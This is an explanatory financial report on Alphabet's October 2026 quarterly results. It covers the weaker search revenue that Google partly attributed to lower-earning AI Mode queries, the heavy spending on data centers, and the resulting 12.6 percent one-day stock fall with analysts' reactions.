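Google also changed how advertisers choose their searches. People type longer and more varied questions into AI search, and an advertiser can't list them all as keywords. Google's AI Max uses the company's models to match ads to searches the advertiser never specified. Google opened it for testing in May 2025 and declared testing complete on 15 April 2026. By July, half a million advertisers were using it. Google planned to retire Dynamic Search Ads, an older automated format, in September 2026 and upgrade its users to AI Max automatically.

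Schindler said AI Max was opening up billions of searches that had previously earned little or nothing, which, if true, could offset lost clicks elsewhere. He also said advertisers who adopt Google's AI-powered campaigns get 15 percent more conversions, or more valuable ones, at a similar return, but that figure came from Google's own measurements. Independent tests published in November 2025 found that advertisers paid more per conversion with AI Max than with older matching methods. They may accept the higher cost for a while and then lower their bids.

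### Confidence and doubts in mid-2026

By the summer of 2026 many analysts thought Google was winning at AI. Young and the Invested (2026) reported that in July Wedbush, an investment firm, called Alphabet the "best-positioned full stack AI offering". "Full stack" means that Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centers, trains its own models and can put them in products with billions of users. Alphabet's shares were up 17 percent for the year.

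The brokerage Rosenblatt Securities is an example of how far opinion had moved. In November 2025 its analyst Barton Crockett rated Alphabet's stock a "hold", with a price target (the level an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year) of $279. He reasoned that if the huge investments in OpenAI paid off, it would be partly at the expense of Google search. On 19 August 2026 a different Rosenblatt analyst, Scott Devitt, rated the stock a "buy", with a target of $410. According to Rosenblatt's summary, Devitt thought concerns about chatbots threatening Google's search business had largely passed, though he based his recommendation more on the cloud business.

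Insider Monkey's *Is Alphabet's Search Risk Really Priced In?* questioned that three days later. A risk is "priced in" when investors already pay less for a share because of it, so expected bad news shouldn't move the price much. If investors had stopped worrying about search, as Devitt's note suggests, the price included little allowance for disappointing search results. Other analysts were no more cautious. Insider Monkey's *Alphabet's $515 Target Looks Ambitious* put the average price target in late August at $425 and the highest at $515. In mid-September, IT-Times' *Alphabet festigt Führungsposition im Suchbereich* (2026) reported that the investment bank Evercore had raised its target and saw Google strengthening its lead in search.

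Alphabet's market value before each fall gives a rough idea of how much investors' expectations had risen. In February 2023, a fall of nearly 8 percent took $100 billion off that value, which implies the company had been worth about $1.3 trillion. The same calculation gives about $1.9 trillion before Cue's testimony and a little under $4 trillion just before the October 2026 fall.

Because Alphabet's stock price depended on Google winning at AI, it could also fall on news unrelated to search. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. He was a vice president of engineering and one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another prominent researcher also went to a rival. The stock dropped about 7 percent, its worst day in more than a year, according to *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026). The drop was nearly as large as the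 one after Cue's testimony, although the departures had no immediate effect on revenue.

Investors worried more persistently about spending. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $91.4 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company planned to spend $175–185 billion that year. It raised the range to $180–190 billion in April and $195–205 billion in July, and expected another significant increase in 2027. Most of this pays for servers and data centers. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, so the spending reduces profit gradually, through a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation had already risen 38 percent in 2025, to $21.1 billion.

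In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than its operations brought in. It raised $49.6 billion by issuing new equity in June, and its long-term debt reached $98.2 billion, up from roughly $16 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the quarter was 2.2 percent above the consensus estimate, but the stock dipped. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, linked the dip to the spending and the negative free cash flow. Morningstar, in *Alphabet earnings*, also thought investors were probably reacting to capital expenditure. It kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share and argued that growth in the cloud and advertising businesses showed the investments were paying off.

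On the July call, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, warned analysts that search growth would be harder to achieve in the third quarter. Search had started to accelerate in the third quarter of 2025, so growth would now be measured against stronger year-earlier quarters. She also expected exchange rates to reduce revenue slightly instead of adding to it. To grow 17 percent again, Search and other revenue would have to reach about $66.2 billion, $9.6 billion more than a year earlier.

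## Alphabet's third-quarter results and earnings call, 28 October 2026

On the evening of 28 October, Alphabet reported revenue of $127.58 billion for July to September 2026, up 25 percent from a year earlier. This was only 0.3 percent below the consensus estimate of $127.97 billion, which *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) took from a poll by the data firm FactSet. The shortfall was larger for "Search and other" revenue, which grew 12 percent to $63.35 billion, while analysts had expected $64.85 billion, according to *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026).

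| July–September 2026 | Result | Change from a year earlier | Consensus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.58bn | +25% | $127.97bn |
| Search and other | $63.35bn | +12% | $64.85bn |
| YouTube ads | $11.2bn | +9% | – |
| Google Network | $7.45bn | +1.4% | – |
| Google Cloud | $30.71bn | +103% | – |
| Operating income | $40.58bn | +30% | – |
| Earnings per share | $2.12 | −26% | about $3.01 |
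| Capital expenditure | $51.36bn | +114% | – |
| Free cash flow | −$9.07bn | from +$24.5bn | about −$2.7bn |

The cash flow forecast comes from CNBC, as cited in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026). Forrester, who writes a newsletter about search, puts the search shortfall at roughly $1.6 billion instead of $1.5 billion, probably because data firms average slightly different sets of forecasts.

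Search revenue missed a forecast that already assumed slower growth. Analysts had expected $64.85 billion, which would have meant growth of just under 15 percent, compared with 17 percent in the second quarter, so they had evidently taken Ashkenazi's July warning into account.

Most of Alphabet's growth now came from renting out computing power and AI models. Cloud revenue rose by about $15.6 billion from a year earlier, of a total increase of about $25 billion. Search added $6.8 billion, after adding $9.1 billion in the second quarter. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, noted that advertising fell from 72 percent of Alphabet's revenue to roughly 64 percent. That is mainly because Cloud revenue doubled, and advertising revenue still grew by more than 10 percent.

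Google Network revenue rose slightly after falling in each of the four previous quarters. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), written for PPC Land, examines figures that Alphabet included in its quarterly filing to the US securities regulator but left out of its press release. Google showed 14 percent fewer ads on other companies' sites and apps than a year earlier, but the average price of showing one rose 14 percent. AdMob, which places ads in apps, grew, while AdSense, which places them on websites, shrank. The AdSense decline may reflect publishers losing visitors to AI answers, though publishers may also have moved to other advertising systems.

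### Spending and cash

Alphabet spent 40 percent of its revenue on data centers, servers and other long-lived assets, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this spending exceeded the operating income of Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, by about $12.2 billion.

Another reason free cash flow was negative was that operating cash flow fell 13 percent to $42.3 billion, even though operating income rose. The fall was mainly due to working capital, the money a company has tied up in things like inventory and unpaid customer bills, which absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that $21.2 billion swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion, still only half the year-earlier figure.

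Part of the money went into inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but it now sells complete computer systems built around its own AI chips, and may have been preparing to deliver more of them.

Free cash flow missed its forecast by about $6.4 billion, four times the shortfall in search revenue, so weak search can explain only a small part of the miss. Alphabet covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock. It had planned to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, which would require another $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year. Ashkenazi repeated on the call that spending would "increase significantly" in 2027.

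### Why profit missed the forecast

Earnings per share were 89 cents below the consensus estimate, mostly because of losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies rather than Google's business. Changes in the value of these stakes usually count toward Alphabet's profit even if it sells nothing. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on these equity securities in the third quarter, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). As a result, net income fell 24 percent even though operating income, which excludes gains and losses on investments, rose 30 percent.

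Huamani reported that the loss reduced earnings per share by 55 cents. Without it, earnings would have been $2.67 a share, still 34 cents short. Profit available to common stockholders was $26.17 billion, or $2.12 a share, which implies about 12.3 billion shares. The remaining shortfall is therefore about $4.2 billion after tax.

Three items could account for some of this. The $1.5 billion search shortfall accounts for 9 or 10 cents a share after tax if all the missing revenue would have been profit. Alphabet also recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two European Union fines under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. The charge accounts for about 8 cents if the fines aren't tax-deductible and analysts hadn't allowed for them. Another 2 cents is the difference between total net income and the part available to common stockholders.

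Even on these generous assumptions, about 14 cents are left. Costs may have been higher than analysts expected. Depreciation, for example, rose 49 percent to $8.4 billion, though analysts could have predicted much of that increase. Payments to partners that send Google traffic are a less likely cause, because they rose about 10 percent, roughly in line with advertising revenue.

The $3.01 estimate may also not be comparable with the reported figure. The Associated Press's first report, published by ABC News as *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), said it was not immediately clear whether the two were comparable. The later version added the effect of the investment loss but did not settle the question. If some analysts included expected investment gains in their forecasts and others did not, their average would not be comparable with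 either $2.12 or $2.67.

The entire search shortfall, whatever its cause, explains at most about a ninth of the profit miss, so the miss matters much less to the question of AI answers than its size suggests.

### What Schindler and Pichai said about search

Pichai said that search queries were growing year over year at their fastest pace in five years. He credited Alphabet's AI investments but did not give the growth rate, according to *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

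An analyst then asked why faster growth in queries was not producing faster growth in revenue. According to Ehsan, Schindler gave several reasons. The first was exchange rates, which Schindler called "the single largest driver of Search deceleration relative to Q2". He also said that retailers in Asia and the Pacific had cut their advertising after the EU ended its customs exemption for low-value imports, and that media and entertainment companies had returned to normal spending after the soccer World Cup lifted the second quarter. Finally, he said that much greater use of AI Mode had slowed revenue "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", but that monetization would improve over time.

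A year earlier, Schindler had said that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search, and that it was too early to tell for AI Mode. On the October 2026 call, he said that AI Mode earned less, but his remark did not cover AI Overviews.

It also seems to be an admission of some cannibalization, meaning that AI Mode took revenue from ordinary search. Extra queries can't reduce total revenue, so AI Mode could slow revenue growth only by replacing some searches that would have earned more. Schindler may have meant only that much of the growth in queries came from a product that didn't yet earn much. That would answer the analyst's question about the gap between queries and revenue, but it would not explain why revenue growth slowed.

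### How much each cause contributed

Schindler ranked currency first but did not quantify any of his reasons. Forrester tried to estimate its effect. In the second quarter, exchange rates had added about one percentage point to Alphabet's total revenue growth. In the third quarter, growth was 25 percent with or without adjusting for currency, and Ashkenazi described currency as a slight headwind. Currency's effect on company-wide growth therefore changed by one or two percentage points at most between the two quarters.

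Search growth fell by about five percentage points, from 17 to 12 percent. Forrester concluded that currency explains one or two of those points, unless search is far more exposed to exchange rates than the rest of Alphabet. Currency could still be the largest single cause, even though the other causes combined would account for most of the slowdown.

His estimate also puts a rough limit on AI Mode's effect. If currency reduced search growth by no more than two points and was the largest cause, AI Mode reduced it by less than two points, or less than about $1.1 billion of revenue in the quarter. This limit holds only if Schindler ranked the causes honestly and left none out. It also covers only the change since the second quarter, and AI Mode may already have been affecting revenue before then.

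Ashkenazi also cited the harder comparison with late 2025, which she had warned about in July. She estimated its effect at about three points and expected it to continue in the fourth quarter. If all three points count toward the five-point slowdown, Schindler's four causes together explain only the other two, and AI Mode can't account for much more than one.

The harder comparison is only part of the explanation. Search revenue rose by less than $0.1 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $63.27 billion to $63.35 billion, compared with about $2.4 billion between the same quarters of 2025. Some of the 2025 increase may have been unusual, but revenue barely grew between the two quarters of 2026 even though queries were growing unusually fast.

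Forrester argued that every reason Google gave is temporary except AI Mode. The World Cup is over, advertisers will adapt to the customs rules, and a hard comparison disappears after a year. AI Mode keeps growing, and Google is promoting it. (Forrester runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so he has an interest in the subject, as he says himself.)

He is right that this cause could grow, but it doesn't have to. The revenue Google loses depends on how many ordinary searches AI Mode replaces and how much less each replacement earns. In an invented example, if 10 percent of ordinary searches move to AI Mode and earn 60 percent less there, revenue is 6 percent lower than it would have been. If the share doubles to 20 percent but the difference in earnings shrinks to 20 percent, the loss is only 4 percent. Google has not published the actual share or the actual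 difference in earnings.

### Paid clicks, prices and queries

The quarterly filing makes it possible to split search revenue into clicks and prices. Paid clicks rose 8 percent from a year earlier and the cost per click rose 4 percent, Rijo reported. Together they give

1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.123

or growth of about 12 percent, the same as for "Search and other" revenue. The match is not independent evidence, because Google calculates the cost per click by dividing its revenue from clicks by the number of clicks. Like that revenue line, the figures also include some ads outside search.

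The figures show that people clicked on more of Google's ads than a year earlier, though growth was slower than in the first half. Paid clicks rose 11 percent over the first nine months of 2026, so they must have risen by roughly 12 or 13 percent in the first half. The cost per click rose 4 percent over the nine months too. Nearly all of the slowdown between the first half and the third quarter was therefore in the number of clicks rather than their price.

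That is a little surprising if currency was the largest cause. Google reports prices in dollars, so when the dollar strengthens, a click in Germany or Japan brings in fewer dollars, but the number of clicks stays the same. This should have slowed the growth of the cost per click. Perhaps prices in local currencies rose fast enough to offset it, or a larger share of the clicks came from countries or industries where clicks are expensive. Rounding could also hide a difference of about a percentage point. Schindler was also comparing the third quarter with the second, while the filing allows a comparison only with the first half as a whole.

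Paid clicks per query are harder to estimate because Google has not published how fast queries grew. The table gives estimates for four assumed growth rates.

| Assumed growth in queries | Paid clicks per query | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | unchanged | +4% |
| 12% | −4% | unchanged |
| 20% | −10% | −7% |
| 30% | −17% | −14% |

If queries grew 20 percent, clicks per query fell to 1.08 ÷ 1.20 = 0.90 of their previous level, and revenue per query fell to 1.12 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.93. If queries grew by more than 8 percent, people clicked on fewer ads per query.

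Query growth of 20 percent or more is plausible. The outside estimates that Kahn cited in 2025 put the growth in Google searches during 2024 at more than 20 percent. If those estimates were right, and Google counts queries in a similar way, the fastest growth in five years must have been higher still. But a single task may now produce more queries. Someone who asks AI Mode a question and two follow-ups has probably made three queries by Google's count, where one search might once have been enough. Pichai also said that people now make more than 50 billion visual searches a month, for instance by pointing a phone camera at something.

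Even a reliable figure for queries would not show whether AI Mode had taken clicks from ads. Suppose that a year ago people made 100 ordinary queries and clicked 5 ads. Now they make 120 queries and click 5.4 ads, which matches the 8 percent rise in paid clicks and an assumed 20 percent rise in queries.

This could happen in two ways. Ordinary queries might have grown to 108, still producing 5 clicks per hundred, while people added 12 AI Mode queries that led to no ad clicks. AI Mode would then not have reduced Google's ad clicks. Or ordinary queries might have shrunk to 90, producing 4.5 clicks, while 30 AI Mode queries produced the other 0.9. In that case AI Mode probably replaced some searches that would have led to more clicks. Paid clicks per query fall by 10 percent either way, and the filing doesn't show which happened. Schindler's statement that AI Mode contributed to the slowdown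 is some evidence that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### Why an AI Mode query may earn less

Ehsan reported that Schindler himself gave one reason, which is that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", an advertising term for the stage when people are still learning about a subject and are not ready to buy. Someone who asks how heat pumps work may buy one a few months later, but an installer will pay much more for a click from a person searching for "heat pump installer near me". Ehsan expects advertisers to bid less for these early queries until Google can show that they lead to sales.

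This reason would also apply to the same queries in ordinary search. If people use AI Mode mostly for research questions, its average earnings will be low even if the AI answer doesn't change how they respond to ads. Google's comparison between AI Mode and traditional search therefore doesn't show how much less the same query would earn in AI Mode, which is what matters when people switch.

Pichai said that AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional ones, and that one in five uses voice, images or documents. He did not present this as an explanation for AI Mode's lower earnings. Long queries might reduce revenue because few advertisers list them as keywords, but Google can also learn more from them about what a person wants. An ad for a sofa, for example, could be more valuable if the query includes the room's size, the budget and the preferred color.

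Other likely reasons are inferences that Google did not confirm in its answer. Ehsan suggested that a long conversational answer may leave less room for paid links than a page of results. People may also get what they need from the answer and not click on anything. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links without measurably changing ad clicks. But an overview sits above a normal results page, where Google can still show its usual ads, whereas AI Mode replaces that page.

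Follow-up questions may make the difference look larger than it is. If a person asks four questions before settling on a hotel and clicks on one ad, Google earns the same total as it would from a single search and the same click, but a quarter as much per query. Revenue per completed task would be a better measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

Google had also not yet put ads into AI Mode in most of the world. It was only starting to show them outside the United States that week, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*, although people in many other countries had been using AI Mode for a year or more. Suppose an AI Mode query earns an average of 6 cents where Google shows ads and nothing elsewhere. If half of all AI Mode queries come from places without ads, the worldwide average is 3 cents. This delay must have caused some of the lower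 monetization in the third quarter, and Google can fix it more easily than a lack of interest in the ads.

### The expansion of ads in AI Mode

Schindler announced on the call that Google was extending ads in AI Mode to international markets. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, counted 10 more countries in the same week. Abu-Fadel reported that in the United States Google was introducing "multi-turn ads", which can appear as a conversation continues.

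The two measures address different causes of low earnings. Showing ads in more countries brings in revenue from queries that earned nothing before, even if advertisers there bid little at first. Multi-turn ads give Google more than one chance to show an ad in a conversation. By the third or fourth question, a person may have moved from general research to comparing products. But these ads may annoy people who came to AI Mode for an answer. Google also has to persuade advertisers that clicks from these conversations lead to sales.

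Google did not say how much it earned from an AI Mode query, how much less that was than from an ordinary search, or when it expected the two to be equal.

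## The stock's fall on 29 October and the reasons analysts gave

Alphabet's shares started falling on the evening of the results. By 6:29 p.m. in New York on 28 October they were down more than 10 percent, at $289.95, Huamani reported. Far fewer people trade after the exchange closes, and a stock that drops in the evening sometimes recovers by morning, but Alphabet's kept falling. It was down 11.8 percent at 11:15 the next morning, according to ABC News' *A potentially historic drop for Alphabet's stock drags the US market lower* (2026), and 12.6 percent at the close.

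Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value, the second-largest one-day loss in dollars for any company. The largest was the chipmaker Nvidia's loss of $593 billion in January 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026). Such records partly reflect how big the largest companies have become. The same 12.6 percent fall in February 2023, when Alphabet was worth about $1.3 trillion, would have erased about $164 billion. But the fall was also much larger in percentage terms than the drops of nearly 8 percent after the Bard error and 7.5 percent after Cue's testimony.

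| | 29 October | 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −12.6% | −1.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.3% | −1.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.4% | −2.9% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.3% | −1.1% |

Four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on Thursday, 29 October, and the index would have risen without Alphabet, Fortune reported. KLA, which makes equipment for chipmakers, rose 5.5 percent after reporting better profits than analysts expected. Some other companies with ties to AI fell after disappointing news of their own. ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, had its largest percentage fall ever after a weak growth forecast, according to Dow Jones' *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026). Caterpillar, which supplies power equipment to data centers, fell 9.3 percent after its revenue came in slightly short of expectations.

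On Friday the selling spread to the rest of the technology sector. Intel fell 28.6 percent after a weak forecast, and two other chipmakers also fell, AMD by 10.9 percent and Nvidia by 4.2 percent. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple each fell between 1.2 and 1.6 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*. Alphabet fell a further 1.4 percent, or roughly $50 billion. trend.at's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026) reported that the companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology stocks, lost about $2 trillion in October. Alphabet's losses on 29 October alone equal about a quarter of that.

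### Slower search growth and cannibalization

Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the slowdown in search growth outweighed everything else in the report, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*. He still recommended buying the stock and expected Google to "prove a winner as AI advertising evolves". Citi also thought the search slowdown mattered most, more than cancelling out the good news from the cloud business, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：降Alphabet目标价至375美元，整体不确定性上升* (2026).

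Search revenue was still growing at 12 percent, but investors were alarmed. David Wagner, head of equity at the investment firm Aptus Capital Advisors, said in a statement that Huamani quoted that in a market worried about AI cannibalizing Google's main business, investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating". They can't observe how many valuable searches AI answers are replacing, so they use the growth rate as a clue. Wagner was impressed by Google's cloud results and said that the problem was "everything else".

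The growth rate is not a very reliable sign of whether AI answers were replacing searches, because the harder comparison with late 2025 and the exchange rates would have slowed growth anyway. But Schindler also said on the call that AI Mode earned less, which made it harder for investors to attribute the slowdown to those two factors alone.

Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, told Marketplace that Google's advertising revenue depends on people spending time on its pages and clicking on things, and that users who rely on AI Overviews aren't clicking on ads. He described this as "Google cannibalizing its own product", but thought the company had no choice, because otherwise "somebody else will".

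The figures don't support his claim as stated, because Google's paid clicks were still growing and Agarwal and Sen had found no measurable effect of overviews on ad clicks. His argument fits AI Mode better, which is what Schindler's admission was about.

News reports differed in how much of the slowdown they blamed on AI. Dow Jones attributed it entirely to the "less lucrative nature of AI search", which goes beyond Schindler's own explanation. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Lang and Uberti's *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026) described AI Mode as only part of the reason. On the evening of the results, MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) reported growing concern among investors that AI was making it harder for Google to earn money from queries.

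### Competition from other chatbots

Michael Smith, a professor of information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, told Marketplace that Google used to compete with Bing and a handful of obscure sites, but now faces OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others with products that are actually competitive.

The third-quarter results gave little support to the old worry that people were abandoning Google for chatbots in large numbers. Growth in Google's queries sped up, when such a shift should have slowed it. Google could still be losing the most valuable searches, or a growing share of all the questions people ask online.

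However, competition can hurt Google even if no users leave. As Shah suggested, Google may offer answers that earn less because people could otherwise get similar answers from ChatGPT. The lost revenue would then look like cannibalization in Google's accounts, even though competition caused it. Investors who blamed chatbots and those who blamed AI Mode might therefore be describing the same loss.

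Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, linked Alphabet's fall to one at Reddit, the discussion site. Reddit said its search traffic had fallen meaningfully and that daily users might decline by a low double-digit percentage by the fourth quarter. Its shares dropped 15 percent, although its advertising revenue had grown 54 percent. According to Newsroom America's summary, Newton thought Google's AI answers were keeping more value on Google's own pages. He thought this leads sites to restrict access and sell their content, so the answers come to depend on licensed material. He expected Google to bear the cost of licensing more easily than most of its challengers.

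Shares in Reddit and Alphabet both fell in the same week. If AI answers simply moved money from websites to Google, Reddit's bad news should have been good news for Alphabet's shareholders. The falls suggest that investors weren't treating websites' losses as Google's gains, though this is weak evidence because both companies had also reported other news.

### Spending and negative cash flow

Newton blamed most of the fall on the scale of Google's investment in AI. Miller also reported for Fox Business that spending was investors' main concern.

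The reasoning is that shareholders eventually need to get cash out of a company. Alphabet was investing more cash than its business produced and borrowing the difference. Its long-term debt had reached $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier, according to Kiplinger. Borrowing had also become expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had passed 5.30 percent earlier in October, its highest since 2002, Fortune reported.

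Goldman Sachs expected the gap to widen. It forecast that capital expenditure would rise from about $203 billion in 2026 to about $350 billion in 2027, with free cash flow of about −$41 billion, as 张 reported in *看了财报后，高盛、摩根大通双双下调谷歌目标价* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Goldman also expected depreciation and similar charges to nearly double from $39 billion to $75 billion, which would reduce profit even if Alphabet stopped building.

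Alphabet's managers replied that they expected returns on this investment to stay well above the cost of capital, and that cash flow would lag until the shortage of computing capacity eased. They could point to $561 billion of signed orders that Google Cloud had not yet fulfilled, about 55 percent of which it expected to become revenue within two years.

Spending is hard to accept as the main explanation because investors already knew about most of it. Alphabet left its 2026 plan unchanged and had warned in July that spending would rise significantly in 2027, so investors had already had a chance to react. *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that the seven largest technology stocks lost $787 billion in a single day in July after Alphabet and Tesla reported heavy spending, although it also mentions uncertainty about the war in Iran.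 Alphabet's own stock only dipped after its July report.

Search revenue was growing 17 percent in July, which is probably the most important difference from October. Another difference is that free cash flow fell well short of its forecast in the third quarter. This was bad news for investors worried about spending, but most of the shortfall came from working capital and may reverse.

### The profit miss and general nerves about AI

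*Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (Kitson, 2026) put the profit miss first. According to Kiplinger, Alphabet had not missed forecasts for both revenue and earnings in the same quarter since late 2022. The largest single item was the loss on Alphabet's investments, which the company attributed to its stake in SpaceX. SpaceX had been publicly traded since June, so investors could have worked out much of that loss from its share price before 28 October. The loss should therefore not have moved Alphabet's stock very far.

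Operating profit, which leaves out such investments, is a better guide to Google's business. Citi put it about 6 percent, or roughly $2.6 billion, below expectations. Search revenue was $1.5 billion short, which could account for more than half of the operating miss if nearly all the missing revenue would have been profit. The $1.0 billion charge for EU fines could account for most of the rest. Search therefore accounted for a much larger share of the operating miss than of the miss on earnings per share.

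Other people thought the stock fell so far because investors were nervous about AI companies in general. John Battelle, who wrote an early book about Google, argued in *Google Crashes, But It Won't Burn* (2026) that the company had become a "proxy for AI overall", so its share price reflected the market's mood as well as the company's performance. He thought investors were torn between greed and the fear that AI companies had invested too much. He had heard that Anthropic's coming stock market debut would be the largest ever. He noted that AT&T Wireless set that record when it went public in April 2000, the month that now marks the dot-com crash.

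Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, said AI spending and financing costs had put the largest technology stocks under pressure for two weeks, and that recent reports had added to it by showing slowing growth in some companies' core businesses. KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June* quoted a note by Joe Tigay of Equity Armor Investments: "We're moving out of the hopes and dreams phase". He called the next phase "show me". Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge thought it was one of the worst earnings seasons for technology companies in memory, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*.

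Lang and Uberti gave another reason why Alphabet's report had such an effect. Earlier scares about AI had usually involved smaller companies with too much debt, and each time the largest companies calmed investors by reporting big profits. This time the bad news came from one of the largest companies.

General market nervousness explains Alphabet's fall on Friday better than its fall on Thursday. On Friday technology stocks fell together, and Alphabet fell less than the Nasdaq Composite. On Thursday most stocks rose while Alphabet had the worst day in its history. Nervous investors may have reacted more strongly to Alphabet's results than calm ones would have, but something in the results must have prompted them to sell. Thursday's fall may also have made investors more nervous on Friday.

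### What the banks changed

At least six banks and brokerages lowered their price targets within a few days.

| Firm | Old target | New target | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $420 | $350 | 17% |
| Citi | $447 | $375 | 16% |
| JPMorgan | $425 | $375 | 12% |
| Goldman Sachs | $435 | $385 | 11% |
| Morgan Stanley | $400 | $375 | 6% |
| TD Cowen | $485 | $460 | 5% |

The Cantor figures come from Sanders (2026), *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from Cantor Fitzgerald*, and those for Morgan Stanley and TD Cowen come from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. The six firms' average price target fell 11 percent, from about $435 to $387, about as much as the stock fell.

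All of them still expected the stock to rise. Alphabet had closed at $324.89 on 28 October, so the 12.6 percent fall brought it to about $284, and even the lowest new target was 23 percent above that. Citi and Goldman kept their "buy" ratings, and Cantor kept its "overweight", a similar rating. Citi cut its target because of greater overall uncertainty. It expected investors to focus on how much AI Overviews and AI Mode earn, sales of Google's AI chips, and spending and cash flow in 2027.

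The CNBC Investing Club, the business broadcaster's stock-picking service, was more cautious. It cut its price target from $400 to $350 and also lowered its rating, but kept its Alphabet shares because of the cloud business, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Investing Club Cuts Alphabet Rating While Holding Its Position* (2026). It would consider buying more at 17 to 18 times earnings.

Goldman's note gives some idea of where an 11 percent cut comes from. Half of its target depends on multiplying Alphabet's expected operating profit by a number that reflects how fast the bank thinks profit will grow. Goldman lowered this multiple from 26 to 24, or by 7.7 percent. It lowered its forecast of 2027 earnings per share by only 3.2 percent, from $15.50 to $15.01. Together these changes give

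24/26 × 15.01/15.50 ≈ 0.894

or a reduction of about 11 percent. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the multiple applies to operating profit and the other half of the target comes from a cash flow forecast. But it suggests that more than two thirds of the cut came from paying less for each dollar of profit, and less than a third from expecting fewer dollars.

### How a small shortfall can cost $500 billion

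Search revenue missed the consensus estimate by $1.5 billion, and Alphabet's market value fell by more than 300 times as much. The textbook valuation gives a sense of how little expectations had to change:

value = cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth)

Suppose the discount rate (the return investors demand) is 3 percentage points above expected growth. The business is then worth about 33 times its yearly cash flow. If investors lowered their forecast of long-term growth by only about 0.43 points, the gap would widen to 3 ÷ 0.874 ≈ 3.43 points and the value would fall 12.6 percent.

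The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of the search shortfall alone. If Alphabet lost $1.5 billion of revenue once, the effect on its value would be tiny. If it lost that amount every quarter for ever, it would lose $6 billion a year, or perhaps $5 billion after tax if all of it would have been profit. Multiplied by 33, that is about $167 billion, a third of the actual fall. The rest would require investors to lower expected growth by about 0.29 percentage points as well.

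The result depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the gap were 5 points, growth expectations would have to fall by 0.72 points to produce the same 12.6 percent drop. Shares whose price depends on growth far in the future therefore fall further after the same cut in expectations. The formula also works only with a positive cash flow, and Alphabet's was negative, so investors have to guess how much cash the company will produce once it stops building so fast.

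Investors could also have widened the gap by demanding a higher return. They may have come to see Alphabet as riskier, which would fit Citi's remark about uncertainty. A rise in general interest rates wasn't the cause, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day from 5.05 to 4.94 percent.

Google Cloud beat the consensus estimate by nearly 6 percent, or about $1.7 billion, slightly more than search missed by, but investors evidently gave more weight to the search miss. One likely reason is that Google has to answer a search whether or not anyone clicks on an ad, so a lost click reduces profit by almost its full price, apart from any payment to a partner such as Apple. An extra dollar of cloud revenue, by contrast, requires spending on chips and electricity, and often on new data centers. Investors may also have learned more about the future from search revenue, because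 they already expected the cloud business to grow very fast.

### Whether investors overreacted

Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College who studies AI, told Marketplace that the drop was an overreaction. He considered Google's revenue problem temporary, because the company had "always been pretty good" at finding ways to earn money from new capabilities. He also said that Google's search revenue, which was $63 billion in the quarter, could carry it through if it had overspent on data centers. Anthropic and OpenAI, he noted, lack that revenue.

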